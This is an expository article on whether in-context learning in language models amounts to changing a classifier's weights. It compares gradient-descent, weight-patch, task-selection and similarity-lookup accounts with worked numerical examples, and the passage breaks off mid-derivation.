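# In-context learning as a change of decision rule: can a frozen language model adapt a classifier from examples?

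## What it means to change a classifier inside a prompt

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Its predictions depend on its parameters, which are numbers set during training that stay fixed while the model processes a prompt. In-context learning happens when examples in the prompt change the model's predictions without changing its parameters. In the simplest case, classification, the prompt contains some labelled examples, called demonstrations, followed by an unlabelled item, the query, which the model has to label.

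Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, give a prompt whose labels are the invented words "foo" and "bar". One line is "The soup was cold and the waiter rude → bar", and another is "A gorgeous evening with old friends → foo". About a dozen such lines precede the unlabeled sentence "I would not go back to that place", and the model continues with "bar". Nothing in its training text tied "bar" to bad evenings out. Without the demonstrations, the same model, with the same parameters, has no basis for favoring either word.

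Few-shot prompting of this kind goes back to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), by Brown, Mann and colleagues, which introduced OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model GPT-3. Researchers had usually adapted models by fine-tuning, which changes the parameters through further training on thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues instead put 10 to 100 demonstrations in the prompt and left the parameters unchanged. Scores often rose, but one cannot tell from a higher score what the demonstrations did. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 76.2% without demonstrations and 86.4% with demonstrations in a fill-in-the-blank format. The gain came at least partly from the format, which lets the model infer that the answer is exactly one word. A model could use that information without learning any new way to choose between answers. Brown and colleagues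 deliberately left open whether a model learns new tasks from its prompt or recognises patterns from its training.

### Classifier weights and threshold

To say what kind of change the demonstrations make, it helps to have a classifier whose parts are in plain view. Suppose two features describe a sentence: x₁, how favourable it is, and x₂, how much it is about food, with zero as the neutral point of each. A linear classifier computes

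score = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

and answers "foo" if the score is positive and "bar" if it is negative. The classifier weights w₁ and w₂ set how strongly each feature moves the decision. The threshold b is a constant that favours one label whatever the item is. The decision boundary is the set of items on which the two labels are equally likely, here those with a score of zero. With two features it is a straight line.

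This example uses three sentences, with mild praise for a train journey at (0.5, −2), a mild complaint about soup at (−0.5, 2), and a rave about a restaurant at (2, 1).

| Rule | Boundary | Train | Soup | Restaurant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = (1, 0), b = 0 | x₁ = 0 | 0.5, foo | −0.5, bar | 2, foo |
| w = (1, 0), b = −1 | x₁ = 1 | −0.5, bar | −1.5, bar | 1, foo |
| w = (1, 1), b = 0 | x₂ = −x₁ | −1.5, bar | 1.5, foo | 3, foo |
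| w = (−1, 0), b = 0 | x₁ = 0, sides exchanged | −0.5, bar | 0.5, foo | −2, bar |

Lowering b by 1 lowers every score by 1, so the boundary moves sideways without turning and the order of the sentences by score stays the same. Raising w₂ from 0 to 1 turns the boundary by 45 degrees, and the train and soup sentences change labels in opposite directions. Changing b alone could not do this, because with w = (1, 0) the train sentence scores higher than the soup sentence at every value of b.

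The last row reverses what the labels mean. The train and soup sentences get the same labels as under w = (1, 1), so an experimenter who tested only those two could not tell a reversal from a new interest in food. The restaurant sentence gets a different label under each rule. Changing w from (1, 0) to (2, 0) with b = 0 doubles every score but keeps the same boundary, so every decision stays the same.

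### Reading a classifier off a language model

A language model has no w and b for "foo" and "bar" written down anywhere. What it does have is a probability for every possible next word, and from these comes the margin:

margin = log P(foo) − log P(bar)

The sign of the margin gives the decision. With natural logarithms, the margin is measured in nats, and a margin of 2 nats means that one label is about seven times as probable as the other under the model. Gao and Gao put the correct label first, so a positive margin means a right answer. In logistic regression, the standard probabilistic form of the linear classifier, the score w·x + b is this same difference of log-probabilities, so the score and the margin are on the same scale.

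Brown and colleagues already classified by comparing the likelihoods of the candidate answers, in most tasks per token so that long labels were not penalised. Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024), in *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, extend this idea to map the decision boundary. They keep the demonstrations fixed and query the model at every point of a 50-by-50 grid over a two-feature space, which gives 2,500 prompts that differ only in the query. They colour each point by the label the model prefers, and the boundary lies where the colours change.

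With the demonstrations fixed, the margin is a function of the query, so it defines a classifier. This function may not be linear, so a feature's weight has to be measured by how far the margin moves when that feature of the query changes and the rest stays the same. This is the idea behind experiments with matched pairs of queries. The baseline for these measurements is the prior, which is what the model would predict from its pretraining alone, without demonstrations. The margin ignores every word other than the two labels, so it can be large even when the model assigns both a low probability.

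### The parts of a transformer

Almost all of this work concerns transformers, the standard architecture for language models. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the computation as a running sum. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. That vector is the initial value of the residual stream at the token's position. Every later component takes the current state of the stream as input and adds its output to the stream. A layer consists of an attention block followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron), and large models have many layers; GPT-3 has 96.

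Attention moves information between positions. An attention block contains several heads, and each head multiplies the residual stream by learned matrices to get three vectors per position: a query q, a key k and a value v. (The query vector exists at every position and is a different thing from the query sentence.) For position i, the head compares qᵢ with the keys at i and all earlier positions, and mixes the values accordingly:

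aᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d), output = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here d is the length of the key vectors. Another learned matrix transforms the output before it is added to the stream. The softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives positive weights that sum to one. If three positions have scores of 2, 0 and 0, the first gets about 79% of the attention and the other two get about 11% each. A good match between query and key therefore copies most of one position's value into another position's stream.

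The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result back. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states that the residual stream is therefore the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions, and that only attention heads take in earlier positions. So the demonstrations can affect the answer only through attention, though the MLPs may transform their contribution before and after.

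A final matrix converts the last position's vector into one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. When each label is a single token, the softmax divides the exponentials of both labels' logits by the same total. This total cancels in the margin, so the margin is the difference between the two logits.

All these matrices are parameters, but the model computes the queries, keys, values and attention shares afresh for every prompt. Demonstrations can therefore affect them without changing the parameters.

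### Two ways to use labelled examples

Outside language models, one common way to use examples is to fit a rule by gradient descent. A loss function measures how wrong the current rule is on the examples. The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and a gradient step moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. For a linear model with squared error, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, write the step as

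Δw = −(η/N) Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

where N is the number of examples, yᵢ is the target for example i, and η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. Let the examples be a pleasant meal at (1, 1) with target +1 for "foo", and a bad meal at (−1, 1) with target −1 for "bar". Start from w = (0, 0) with η = 1. The step is then ½[(1, 1) − (−1, 1)] = (1, 0), the first rule in the table. Both meals are about food, so that feature cancels and only favourability gets a weight.

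A nearest-neighbour classifier keeps the examples without fitting anything to them, finds the one most similar to the new item and returns its label. In a softer version, the prediction is a weighted sum of all the examples' labels, Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ, with larger weights for more similar examples. Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Adaptive Inference*, use this same sum to describe both classical kernel regression and transformers on regression tasks. In the transformers, the attention pattern supplies the αᵢ.

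The two methods can give identical answers. After one gradient step from zero, the score of a new item x is (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ·x), which is a sum of labels weighted by similarity if the dot product measures similarity. For the train sentence at (0.5, −2), the two dot products are −1.5 and −2.5, and ½[−1.5 + 2.5] = 0.5, the same score as in the table. The methods differ in other ways. Softmax shares cannot be negative, whereas dot products can, and further gradient steps correct the errors that remain on the examples, which a plain vote never does.

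### Four meanings of "the model updates its weights"

Taken literally, the phrase means that the stored parameters change. That is true of fine-tuning and false of prompting.

Saying that a prompt changes a classifier can also be a claim about behaviour, that given the demonstrations, the model classifies as if its classifier weights had changed. Yao and colleagues write this in general form, with a context c that determines adapted parameters θ(c) and a prediction f(x; θ(c)). If the family of functions f is broad enough, any dependence on context fits that form. The claim can turn out false only when the family is narrow, such as linear rules over a few named features. The demonstrations might, for example, have changed the bias b but not the weights w.

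On a third reading, changing the classifier means that some altered set of weights would give the same output with no demonstrations in the prompt. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves a result of this type and calls the update implicit because the hardware never computes it. This condition is easy to meet for one item at a time. For a linear rule and any single non-zero x, some change to w will produce any chosen score. The update derived in *Learning without training* is likewise specific to a query token. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) sets a stricter standard for calling a learning algorithm equivalent to in-context learning. When run on the demonstrations, the algorithm must produce one altered model that matches the prompted model on every test item.

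Finally, the phrase can mean that the forward pass, a single run of the network from input to output, literally performs optimisation by building a loss from the demonstrations and following its gradient.

Each of these claims needs its own evidence. A measured change in how much each feature counts does not identify the mechanism, since a fitted rule and a similarity vote can produce the same scores. An equivalent change of weights does not imply optimisation either, because, as Dherin and colleagues themselves note, any sequence of additive changes to a weight matrix can be rewritten as gradient descent on a suitably chosen linear loss. Evidence that some transformer parameters carry out gradient descent, or that a small transformer trained only on regression problems finds them, also does not show that training on ordinary text produces such parameters, as Shen and colleagues point out.

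### Four accounts, and what would tell them apart

- Gradient descent in the forward pass: von Oswald and colleagues propose that attention layers carry out steps of gradient descent on a loss constructed from the demonstrations.
- A patch to the weights: Dherin and colleagues show that attention over a context, followed by an MLP, gives the same output as the block without that context and with a small, highly structured change to the MLP's weights.
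- Task selection: Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, argue that the model infers which latent concept, out of those behind its training documents, the demonstrations share, and predicts accordingly.
- Lookup by similarity: Gao and Gao find, for two-class tasks in three pretrained models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, that attention heads match the query's class against the classes of the demonstrations and copy out the labels that go with them.

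Flipping the labels, for instance by marking good reviews "negative", is one way to distinguish these accounts. In a gradient step, the labels set the direction of the change, so swapping them pushes the classifier weights the opposite way. A lookup can copy a flipped label as easily as a normal one, although the word's ordinary meaning may interfere. Task selection requires the reversed task to be among the concepts available from pretraining, and if that task is very improbable, selecting it should take many demonstrations.

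Demonstrations might change the relative weight of different features, or they might only move every margin by the same amount. The latter is a threshold shift, which a model could produce just by tracking which label is more common in the prompt. The shape of the boundary also depends on the mechanism. Gradient descent on a linear model gives a flat boundary in whatever features the model uses, whereas a lookup can give one that bends around individual demonstrations. If prompting is gradient descent, it should also resemble actual training on the same examples, even in small ways. For example, their order should make no difference, because a gradient step averages over all of them at once.

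The patch account is harder to test in any of these ways because the equivalence is an algebraic identity, which holds whether the prompted model classifies well, badly or not at all. A test could disprove only additional claims about what the patch looks like or how it varies from query to query.

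## The view that the forward pass performs gradient descent

Von Oswald and colleagues proved that a single linear attention layer can carry out one step of gradient descent exactly, by writing down parameters that do it. Linear attention differs from standard attention only in having no softmax, so the head multiplies each value by the raw dot product of query and key and adds up the results.

### A gradient step written as attention

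The layer receives one token per demonstration, which holds the features and the target side by side as (xᵢ, yᵢ). The query item's token is (x, 0), with an empty slot where the target would be. A gradient step on squared error changes the score of x by

Δw·x = (η/N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)(xᵢ·x)

Each term multiplies the current error on one demonstration by the dot product of that demonstration with the query item. Attention also computes a sum of values times dot products, so it only remains to choose the matrices:

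- The query and key matrices keep the features and drop the target slot, which makes the dot product xᵢ·x.
- The value matrix computes w·xᵢ − yᵢ and puts it in the target slot.
- The output matrix multiplies everything by η/N.

The attention output is then −Δw·x, and a final multiplication by −1 corrects the sign. The starting rule w is part of the value matrix and is zero in what follows. Since w·x has no constant term, a threshold would have to come from an extra feature that equals 1 for every item.

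Suppose the demonstrations are (1, 0) with target +1 and (0, 1) with target −1, and let the step size η/N be 0.5. Gradient descent moves w from zero to 0.5[(1, 0) − (0, 1)] = (0.5, −0.5). The query item (2, 1) then scores 0.5·2 − 0.5·1 = 0.5. The attention layer gets there by another route:

| Demonstration | Target | Dot product with (2, 1) | Target × dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | +1 | 2 | 2 |
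| (0, 1) | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The last column sums to 1, and multiplying that sum by 0.5 gives the same score, 0.5, without the layer computing the vector (0.5, −0.5).

Like any single gradient step from zero, this is a similarity-weighted vote, so we can't use it to tell the gradient account from the lookup account. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge the voting description but call it limited because it considers only one layer.

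The two accounts differ at the second step, which is easier to see with a new pair of demonstrations, (1, 0) with target +1 and (1, 1) with target −1. One step of size 0.5 gives w = 0.5[(1, 0) − (1, 1)] = (0, −0.5). The second demonstration then scores −0.5, which is on the correct side. The first has the same dot product with itself as with the second, so the two votes cancel and it scores 0, as it would if the same vote were repeated.

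But the layer updates the demonstrations' tokens as well as the query item's. It subtracts the new rule's score from each target, so the targets +1 and −1 become +1 and −0.5. A second layer of the same kind uses these remainders as its targets and adds 0.5[(1, 0) − 0.5·(1, 1)] = (0.25, −0.25) to the rule. The implied rule is now (0.25, −0.75), under which the first demonstration scores 0.25 and gets the right label. With further layers, the rule approaches (1, −2), which fits both original targets exactly.

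### What trained toy transformers do

Nearly all the evidence on whether training finds such parameters comes from small transformers trained on synthetic regression. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) set up the standard test in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* For every prompt they drew a new random weight vector w with 20 entries, computed each target as w·xᵢ, and had the model predict the target of one more item. Because w changes with every prompt, the model has to work it out from the demonstrations. Their transformers performed about as well as least squares, which minimises the squared error outright and is optimal for this task. One of the weaker methods in the comparison estimates w by averaging yᵢxᵢ, which is, up to a scale factor, one gradient step from w = 0.

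Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, also showed that transformer layers can represent gradient descent. They constructed a chain of layers, including MLPs, that performs one gradient step with a penalty on large weights. They then found that trained transformers make predictions similar to those of explicit learning algorithms. Transformers with enough capacity match ridge regression, which is least squares with such a penalty. Von Oswald and colleagues objected that similar predictions don't show whether the trained parameters resemble the construction.

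Von Oswald and colleagues used a model small enough for them to inspect its parameters directly. They trained one linear attention layer on regression prompts with ten features and ten demonstrations, and compared it with one gradient step whose learning rate they had tuned. The two reached the same loss and implied almost the same linear rule. After a simple rescaling, the trained matrices matched the construction, and averaging them with the constructed ones left the loss unchanged. When the researchers enlarged the inputs beyond the training range, the learning rate became too large for the gradient step, and the layer's error rose along with the step's. They call such a network a mesa-optimiser, meaning a trained model that itself runs an optimisation process.

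Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, consider one linear attention layer, with features drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution and targets that are linear apart from noise. They prove that any parameters that minimise the training loss give the prediction η Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ·x), which is the result of one gradient descent step on the least-squares loss, starting from zero weights. Their proof first rewrites the training loss as a constant plus the average squared distance between the layer's implied weight vector and the ridge regression solution. Ridge regression requires inverting a matrix built from all the demonstrations, which a single linear layer cannot do. The closest it can get is a well-chosen multiple of Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, show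 that training by gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, reaches this optimum.

The theorem describes the best that a weak architecture can do. Mahankali and colleagues also show that if the features have unequal variances or correlate with one another, the optimum becomes a preconditioned step, in which a fixed matrix rescales the gradient. If the targets come from a nonlinear function instead, such as a random neural network, under mild conditions the best layer still takes one gradient step on a linear model, because it can represent nothing better.

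Von Oswald and colleagues found that a transformer with several linear layers usually beats the same number of steps of plain gradient descent. Its behaviour fits a variant they call GD++, in which each layer also transforms the features to correct for the loss being steeper in some directions than in others. In a five-layer model, they had to tune two numbers per layer to get this match, and averaging the trained parameters with constructed ones no longer preserved the loss. The evidence about mechanism is therefore weaker for this model than for a one-layer model.

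Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argue that gradient descent is the wrong comparison. They trained a transformer on the linear task, using softmax attention and the architecture of GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI language model. To follow its progress through the layers, they fitted a separate readout to each one. They also recovered an implied weight vector by giving the model many query items with the same demonstrations and fitting a linear rule to its answers.

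The method that matched was Iterative Newton. Least squares needs the inverse of the matrix S = XᵀX, where the rows of X are the demonstrations' features. Iterative Newton improves an estimate M of that inverse by the rule

M ← 2M − MSM

With one feature, each iteration squares the relative error, so an error of 10% becomes 1% and then 0.01%. Gradient descent only multiplies the error by a constant factor at each step. That factor is close to 1 when the features are strongly correlated or have very different scales, which makes progress slow.

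In Fu and colleagues' model, each middle layer advanced the prediction by about three Newton iterations. Some layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps, and correlated features hardly slowed the model down. These results rule out one plain gradient step per layer in that model, but they don't show that it uses Newton's method, since other algorithms can converge equally fast. Fu and colleagues cite a later finding that a variant of gradient descent can mimic Iterative Newton. The broader claim that successive layers improve a fit to the demonstrations still holds for toy regression, and it distinguishes such a model from one that takes a single vote.

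### From regression to classification

Squared error suits classifiers poorly because it penalises a score of 3 when the target is +1, even though the predicted label is right. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (Zhang and Cao, 2026) instead uses an exponential loss, for which the softmax gives exactly the example weights required for a normalized gradient step.

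Write each demonstration as zᵢ = yᵢxᵢ, with yᵢ equal to +1 or −1. For a rule with classifier weights θ, the number θ·zᵢ is then positive when the rule gets demonstration i right. The loss is the average of exp(−θ·zᵢ), and its gradient is minus the average of exp(−θ·zᵢ) zᵢ. Dividing the gradient by the loss cancels the 1/N in both and leaves

−∇L(θ)/L(θ) = Σᵢ pᵢzᵢ, where pᵢ = exp(−θ·zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−θ·zⱼ)

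These pᵢ are softmax shares, so a standard attention head computes the sum if its query is −θ and the zᵢ are both its keys and its values. Multiplying the result by a learning rate and adding it to θ is one step of normalised gradient descent. Zhang and Cao prove that L such layers carry out L steps exactly, with one head per layer.

The demonstrations (1, 0) with label +1 and (1, 1) with label −1 become z₁ = (1, 0) and z₂ = (−1, −1). Starting from θ = 0 with a learning rate of 1, each gets half the attention and θ moves to (0, −0.5), the same rule as after the squared-error step. This gives θ·z₁ = 0 and θ·z₂ = 0.5. In the next layer, the first demonstration, which is still on the decision boundary, gets about 62% of the attention and the second gets 38%. The new θ is roughly (0.25, −0.88), which classifies both correctly.

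In a lookup, attention goes to the demonstrations most similar to the query item, but in this model it goes to those that the current rule handles worst, whatever the query item is. The demonstrations therefore produce one θ that applies to every query item, as the stricter standard for equivalence requires.

Many straight boundaries can separate the two classes, and depth determines which one the model gives. In Zhang and Cao's setup, a linear rule without a threshold generates the labels, so at least one boundary through the origin separates the classes. As the number of layers L grows, the direction of θ approaches that of the maximum-margin boundary, which lies as far as possible from the nearest demonstration. "Margin" here means a distance, not a difference of log-probabilities. In the example, this direction is (1, −2). The error in direction shrinks at least as fast as 1/L. For ordinary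 gradient descent, the corresponding bound shrinks only like log log L / log L, so extra layers would help very little.

Zhang and Cao also trained one layer to reproduce a step of ordinary gradient descent, and proved that its parameters converge to those of a normalised step instead. Applying this trained layer repeatedly gave results close to those of normalised gradient descent, and better than those of ordinary gradient descent, on feature distributions it had not seen in training. They also trained models of 5, 10 and 20 repeated layers from scratch. The 20-layer model's parameters had the predicted pattern, although the proof does not cover this kind of training. In all these experiments the model outputs θ and never has to label a query item.

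Transformers can implement faster methods for classification too. Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024) prove in *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* that transformers with linear attention and simple MLP layers can approximate second-order methods for logistic regression. The number of extra layers grows only logarithmically with the accuracy required.

### When the model has to output a label

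Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, trained one-layer transformers to give the label directly. Each prompt has 100 demonstrations and five classes. The demonstrations are points on a sphere, and each point belongs to the class whose hidden centre is nearest. The usual loss for this task is cross-entropy, minus the log-probability of the correct class. They prove that linear attention can take one gradient step from zero on this loss, and their trained linear layer behaved almost exactly like such a step.

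For softmax attention, Dragutinović and colleagues derive kernel gradient descent. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two items are, and training with one amounts to fitting a linear model on a much larger set of features without computing them explicitly. They use the Gaussian kernel, exp(−|x − x′|²/2σ²), which falls off with distance at a rate set by the width σ. One gradient step from zero gives each class a score proportional to the sum of the kernel values between the query and that class's demonstrations. Softmax attention divides this sum by the total over all demonstrations, so they describe it as a step with a learning rate that depends on the context.

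This learning rate is smaller when many demonstrations lie near the query item, so it varies between query items, and no single trained kernel model has exactly the same output probabilities as the layer. But for a given item, the learning rate multiplies all the class scores by the same positive number, which changes the model's confidence but not its decision. Consistent with this, kernel gradient descent with a fixed learning rate was about as accurate in experiments as the trained softmax layer but had a higher loss.

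Linear and softmax attention produced different decision boundaries. With points on a circle, the linear layer had trouble with classes that occupied small, dense regions, because many fairly close points with another label could outweigh even a demonstration identical to the query. The softmax layer could narrow its kernel to fit these regions. Most of the trained softmax layers attended to similar demonstrations and copied their labels, while a few attended to the most distant demonstrations and ruled out their labels. Copying the labels of similar demonstrations is what the lookup account describes, so for a single softmax layer, "kernel gradient descent" and "lookup by similarity" are two names for the same computation.

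*Softmax > Linear* mostly concerns which class wins. Rysmakhanov, Letey and colleagues (2026), in *In-context classification*, ask whether the probabilities are right as well. Their labels are random, with a probability that depends on a hidden direction, so even a perfect model makes mistakes. A linear attention layer produces one number, and a softmax turns it into the probabilities of two classes, which makes that number the margin. In their simplified model it is

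margin ≈ x·(A·(d/N) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ + a·(1/N) Σᵢ yᵢ)

where yᵢ is 1 or 0, d is the number of features, and the matrix A and the vector a are what the model learns in training. With unlimited training prompts, A becomes a multiple of the identity matrix and a becomes zero. What remains is once more a similarity-weighted sum, close to one gradient step from zero. Every term contains x, so the margin at x = 0 is always zero. Demonstrations can turn this model's boundary but cannot shift it away from the origin.

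Rysmakhanov and colleagues then calculate that the margin equals the true log-odds times a scale factor, plus noise from having few demonstrations and noise from having few training prompts. More demonstrations always reduce the error, which they attribute to the averaging built into linear attention. More training prompts reduce the noise but can make an underconfident model overconfident. A margin of 2 nats from such a model can therefore correspond to true odds well above or below seven to one. Their trained softmax layer followed this pattern only roughly, and its margins varied less than the linear theory predicts.

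### What a real prompt lacks

These existence proofs and training results all depend on special inputs, architectures and training objectives. In a language model all three are different.

A toy transformer usually receives an item and its label in one token, or already multiplied together. In the restaurant prompt, an item covers several tokens and the label comes after it. Von Oswald and colleagues tested a simpler version of this problem by giving a two-layer transformer the features and targets in alternating tokens. Despite having two layers, it learned to match only one gradient step. Just before its loss dropped to that level, the first layer's output became sensitive to the neighbouring token, which suggests that the layer was copying each target next to its features. Training took about ten times as long, and it worked only with softmax in the first layer.

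On regression, a single layer with the standard softmax could not match one gradient step, and deeper softmax models followed their construction less closely than linear ones did. The derivations for classification avoid these problems by changing the loss or the kernel.

Von Oswald and colleagues show that when an MLP precedes an attention layer, the attention layer can take a gradient step on whatever features the MLP computes. They tested this on sine curves, which no linear function of the raw input can fit. A language model could in principle do the same with an internal feature for how favourable a review is.

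The most important difference between toy transformers and language models may be the training objective. A toy transformer sees a new rule in every training prompt, so it can lower its loss only by fitting the demonstrations, whereas training on ordinary text doesn't directly require a model to do this. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning and thought other mechanisms might also produce it.

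### The extension to GPT models

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, brought the idea to pretrained language models. They started from an older result about linear layers. Suppose a layer has the weight matrix W₀ and gradient descent trains it on inputs x′ᵢ. The update is a sum of outer products, ΔW = Σᵢ eᵢ ⊗ x′ᵢ, where eᵢ is the error signal for input i multiplied by minus the learning rate. For a new input x, the trained layer gives

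(W₀ + ΔW)x = W₀x + Σᵢ eᵢ(x′ᵢ·x)

The sum on the right is linear attention, with error signals as values and training inputs as keys. Dai and colleagues call this the dual form and use it in reverse, to interpret attention as a weight update. Without the softmax and the scaling factor, an attention head's output is the sum of two parts, one from the query item's own tokens and one from the demonstrations. The second part equals an update Σᵢ (W_V x′ᵢ) ⊗ (W_K x′ᵢ) applied to the attention query, where W_V and W_K are the head's value and key matrices. The values W_V x′ᵢ take the place of the error signals, and Dai and colleagues call them meta-gradients. They conclude that in-context learning is implicit fine-tuning.

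To test this, they compared prompting with actual fine-tuning in two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on six classification datasets. They made the fine-tuning as similar to prompting as they could. It used the same demonstrations (at most 32) in the same order, went through them once, and changed only the key and value matrices.

| Measure, averaged over six datasets | 1.3B | 2.7B | For comparison |
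|---|---|---|---|
| Items corrected by fine-tuning that prompting also got right | 85.6% | 89.4% | none given |
| Cosine similarity of the changes in attention output | 0.186 | 0.225 | about 0 for random changes |
| Cosine similarity of attention within the query item, prompted and fine-tuned | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.338 and 0.355 for prompted and untuned |
| Rank correlation of attention to the demonstrations | 0.193 | 0.214 | about 0 for random attention |

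The high figures in the first row need to be compared with the model's overall accuracy. On SST2, a dataset of positive and negative sentences, the prompted 1.3B model got 92.7% of all items right and 91.8% of the items that fine-tuning had corrected, so the measure shows no special overlap on this dataset. The cosine similarities of about 0.2 are clearly above chance, but they correspond to angles of 77 to 79 degrees, close to a right angle. Random changes are also an easy baseline to beat, because any two methods that push a model towards the same correct labels are likely to change its internal state in somewhat similar directions, whatever their mechanisms.

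The accuracies also differed. Averaged over the six datasets, the 1.3B model scored 55.4% with no demonstrations, 64.2% after a single pass of fine-tuning on the demonstrations, and 75.5% with the same demonstrations in the prompt. Fine-tuning gave less than half the improvement that prompting did, though some of this gap may come from the set-up, because Dai and colleagues picked the demonstrations that worked best for prompting. Shen and colleagues dispute that language models learn from prompts by gradient descent at all.

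Dai and colleagues also support the view with an experiment based on momentum, a standard addition to gradient descent that carries part of the earlier gradients into each new step. By analogy, they added a sum of earlier value vectors, weighted toward recent ones, to the attention output. In models of 350 million parameters trained from scratch, this raised average in-context accuracy on six tasks from 51.9% to 54.7%. But the change also gives recent tokens more weight, which they note is known to help language models anyway, so the gain is only weak evidence that the forward pass performs gradient descent.

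In *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens*, Ren and Liu (2023) point out that Dai and colleagues never specify the loss or the training data for the implicit gradient, and they call the comparison "more of a formal resemblance". They supply both and keep the softmax by treating it as a kernel. Any softmax attention layer then equals one gradient step on a kernel model, with the keys as training inputs and the values as targets. The loss is minus the sum of the dot products between the targets and the model's predictions, divided by a constant.

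This loss keeps falling as the predictions grow in the direction of the targets, and it does not measure how far they are from the targets. Its gradient does not depend on the current weights, so a second step on the same data would repeat the first without correcting its errors. The equivalence also holds for every softmax attention layer, including an untrained one with random parameters. The demonstrations (1, 0) and (1, 1) required a second step that responded to the errors left by the first, and neither form of the duality gives a reason to expect such a step in GPT.

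## The view that context acts as a patch to the weights

Von Oswald and colleagues had to choose their attention matrices carefully to get a gradient step. Dherin and colleagues assume almost nothing about attention in their proof (posted July 2025, revised June 2026). The demonstrations affect the MLP only by changing its input, and a suitable change to the MLP's weights would have the same effect on its output.

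### Deriving the patch

Let x be the query, treated here as a single token, and let C be the context, which here means the demonstrations. A(x) is the attention output at the query's position when the query stands alone, and A(C, x) is the output when the context comes before it. The MLP starts by multiplying its input by a weight matrix W. We want a patch ΔW that gives the query alone the same result as the query with its context:

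(W + ΔW) A(x) = W A(C, x)

Subtracting W A(x) from both sides leaves

ΔW A(x) = W [A(C, x) − A(x)]

So the patch only has to turn one particular vector, A(x), into another. This matrix does it:

ΔW = W [A(C, x) − A(x)] A(x)ᵀ / |A(x)|²

When the patch multiplies A(x), the product A(x)ᵀA(x) equals |A(x)|² and cancels the denominator. The rest of the MLP then receives exactly what it would have received with the demonstrations in place. This requires only that A(x) is not zero. The patch is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one, meaning all its rows are multiples of the same vector, A(x).

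Many other matrices also satisfy the equation, because it fixes only the dot product of each row of ΔW with A(x). The part of a row that points along A(x) determines this dot product, and any part at right angles to A(x) only makes the row longer. The formula leaves those parts out, so it gives the smallest patch that works, measured by the square root of the sum of the squared entries (the Frobenius norm). The patch therefore also leaves W's output unchanged for every input at right angles to A(x).

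In a real transformer, the attention output also bypasses the MLP and is added directly to the residual stream. Patching W doesn't account for this path, so Dherin and colleagues also add the vector A(C, x) − A(x) to the MLP's final bias. This works like a task vector, which researchers add to a model's activations to make it perform a task. They repeat the procedure block by block to cover the whole network.

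### One patch per query

Let W be the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged. Suppose that A(x) = (1, 0) for some query and that the demonstrations change it to A(C, x) = (1, 1). The difference is (0, 1), and the patch is

ΔW = (0, 1)ᵀ (1, 0) = [0 0; 1 0]

with a semicolon between the rows. It has a single 1 in the lower left. The patched matrix [1 0; 1 1] turns (1, 0) into (1, 1), as required.

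With the same demonstrations, a second query might have A(x′) = (0, 1) and A(C, x′) = (1, 1). The difference is (1, 0), and this time the patch has its 1 in the upper right. The first patch fails on this query because it leaves (0, 1) unchanged, since (0, 1) is at right angles to the vector that patch was built for.

Adding the two patches gives the matrix [1 1; 1 1], which gives the right output for both queries. But suppose the demonstrations don't change the attention output for a third query, with A(x″) = (1, 1). No matrix can give the right output for all three queries, because any matrix that turns both (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (1, 1), including this one, must turn their sum, (1, 1), into (2, 2).

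The theorem therefore provides a separate patch for each query rather than one new classifier. Dherin and colleagues accept this and conclude that, in general, no single fixed update can represent a context exactly. This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to know what rule the demonstrations produced, because a rule must also cover items not yet queried.

A second limitation is that the formula contains A(C, x), so the patch can't be written down until attention has been run over the demonstrations. The formula is the same whether attention fitted a linear rule to the demonstrations, copied the label of the nearest one, or responded only to their punctuation. It is the same even in a network with random, untrained weights.

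### The patch as gradient descent

Dherin and colleagues also describe the patch as the result of a learning process. They add the context one token at a time and compute the patch after each token. If Wᵢ is the patched matrix after tokens c₁ to cᵢ, the next change is

Wᵢ₊₁ − Wᵢ = W [A(c₁, …, cᵢ₊₁, x) − A(c₁, …, cᵢ, x)] A(x)ᵀ / |A(x)|²

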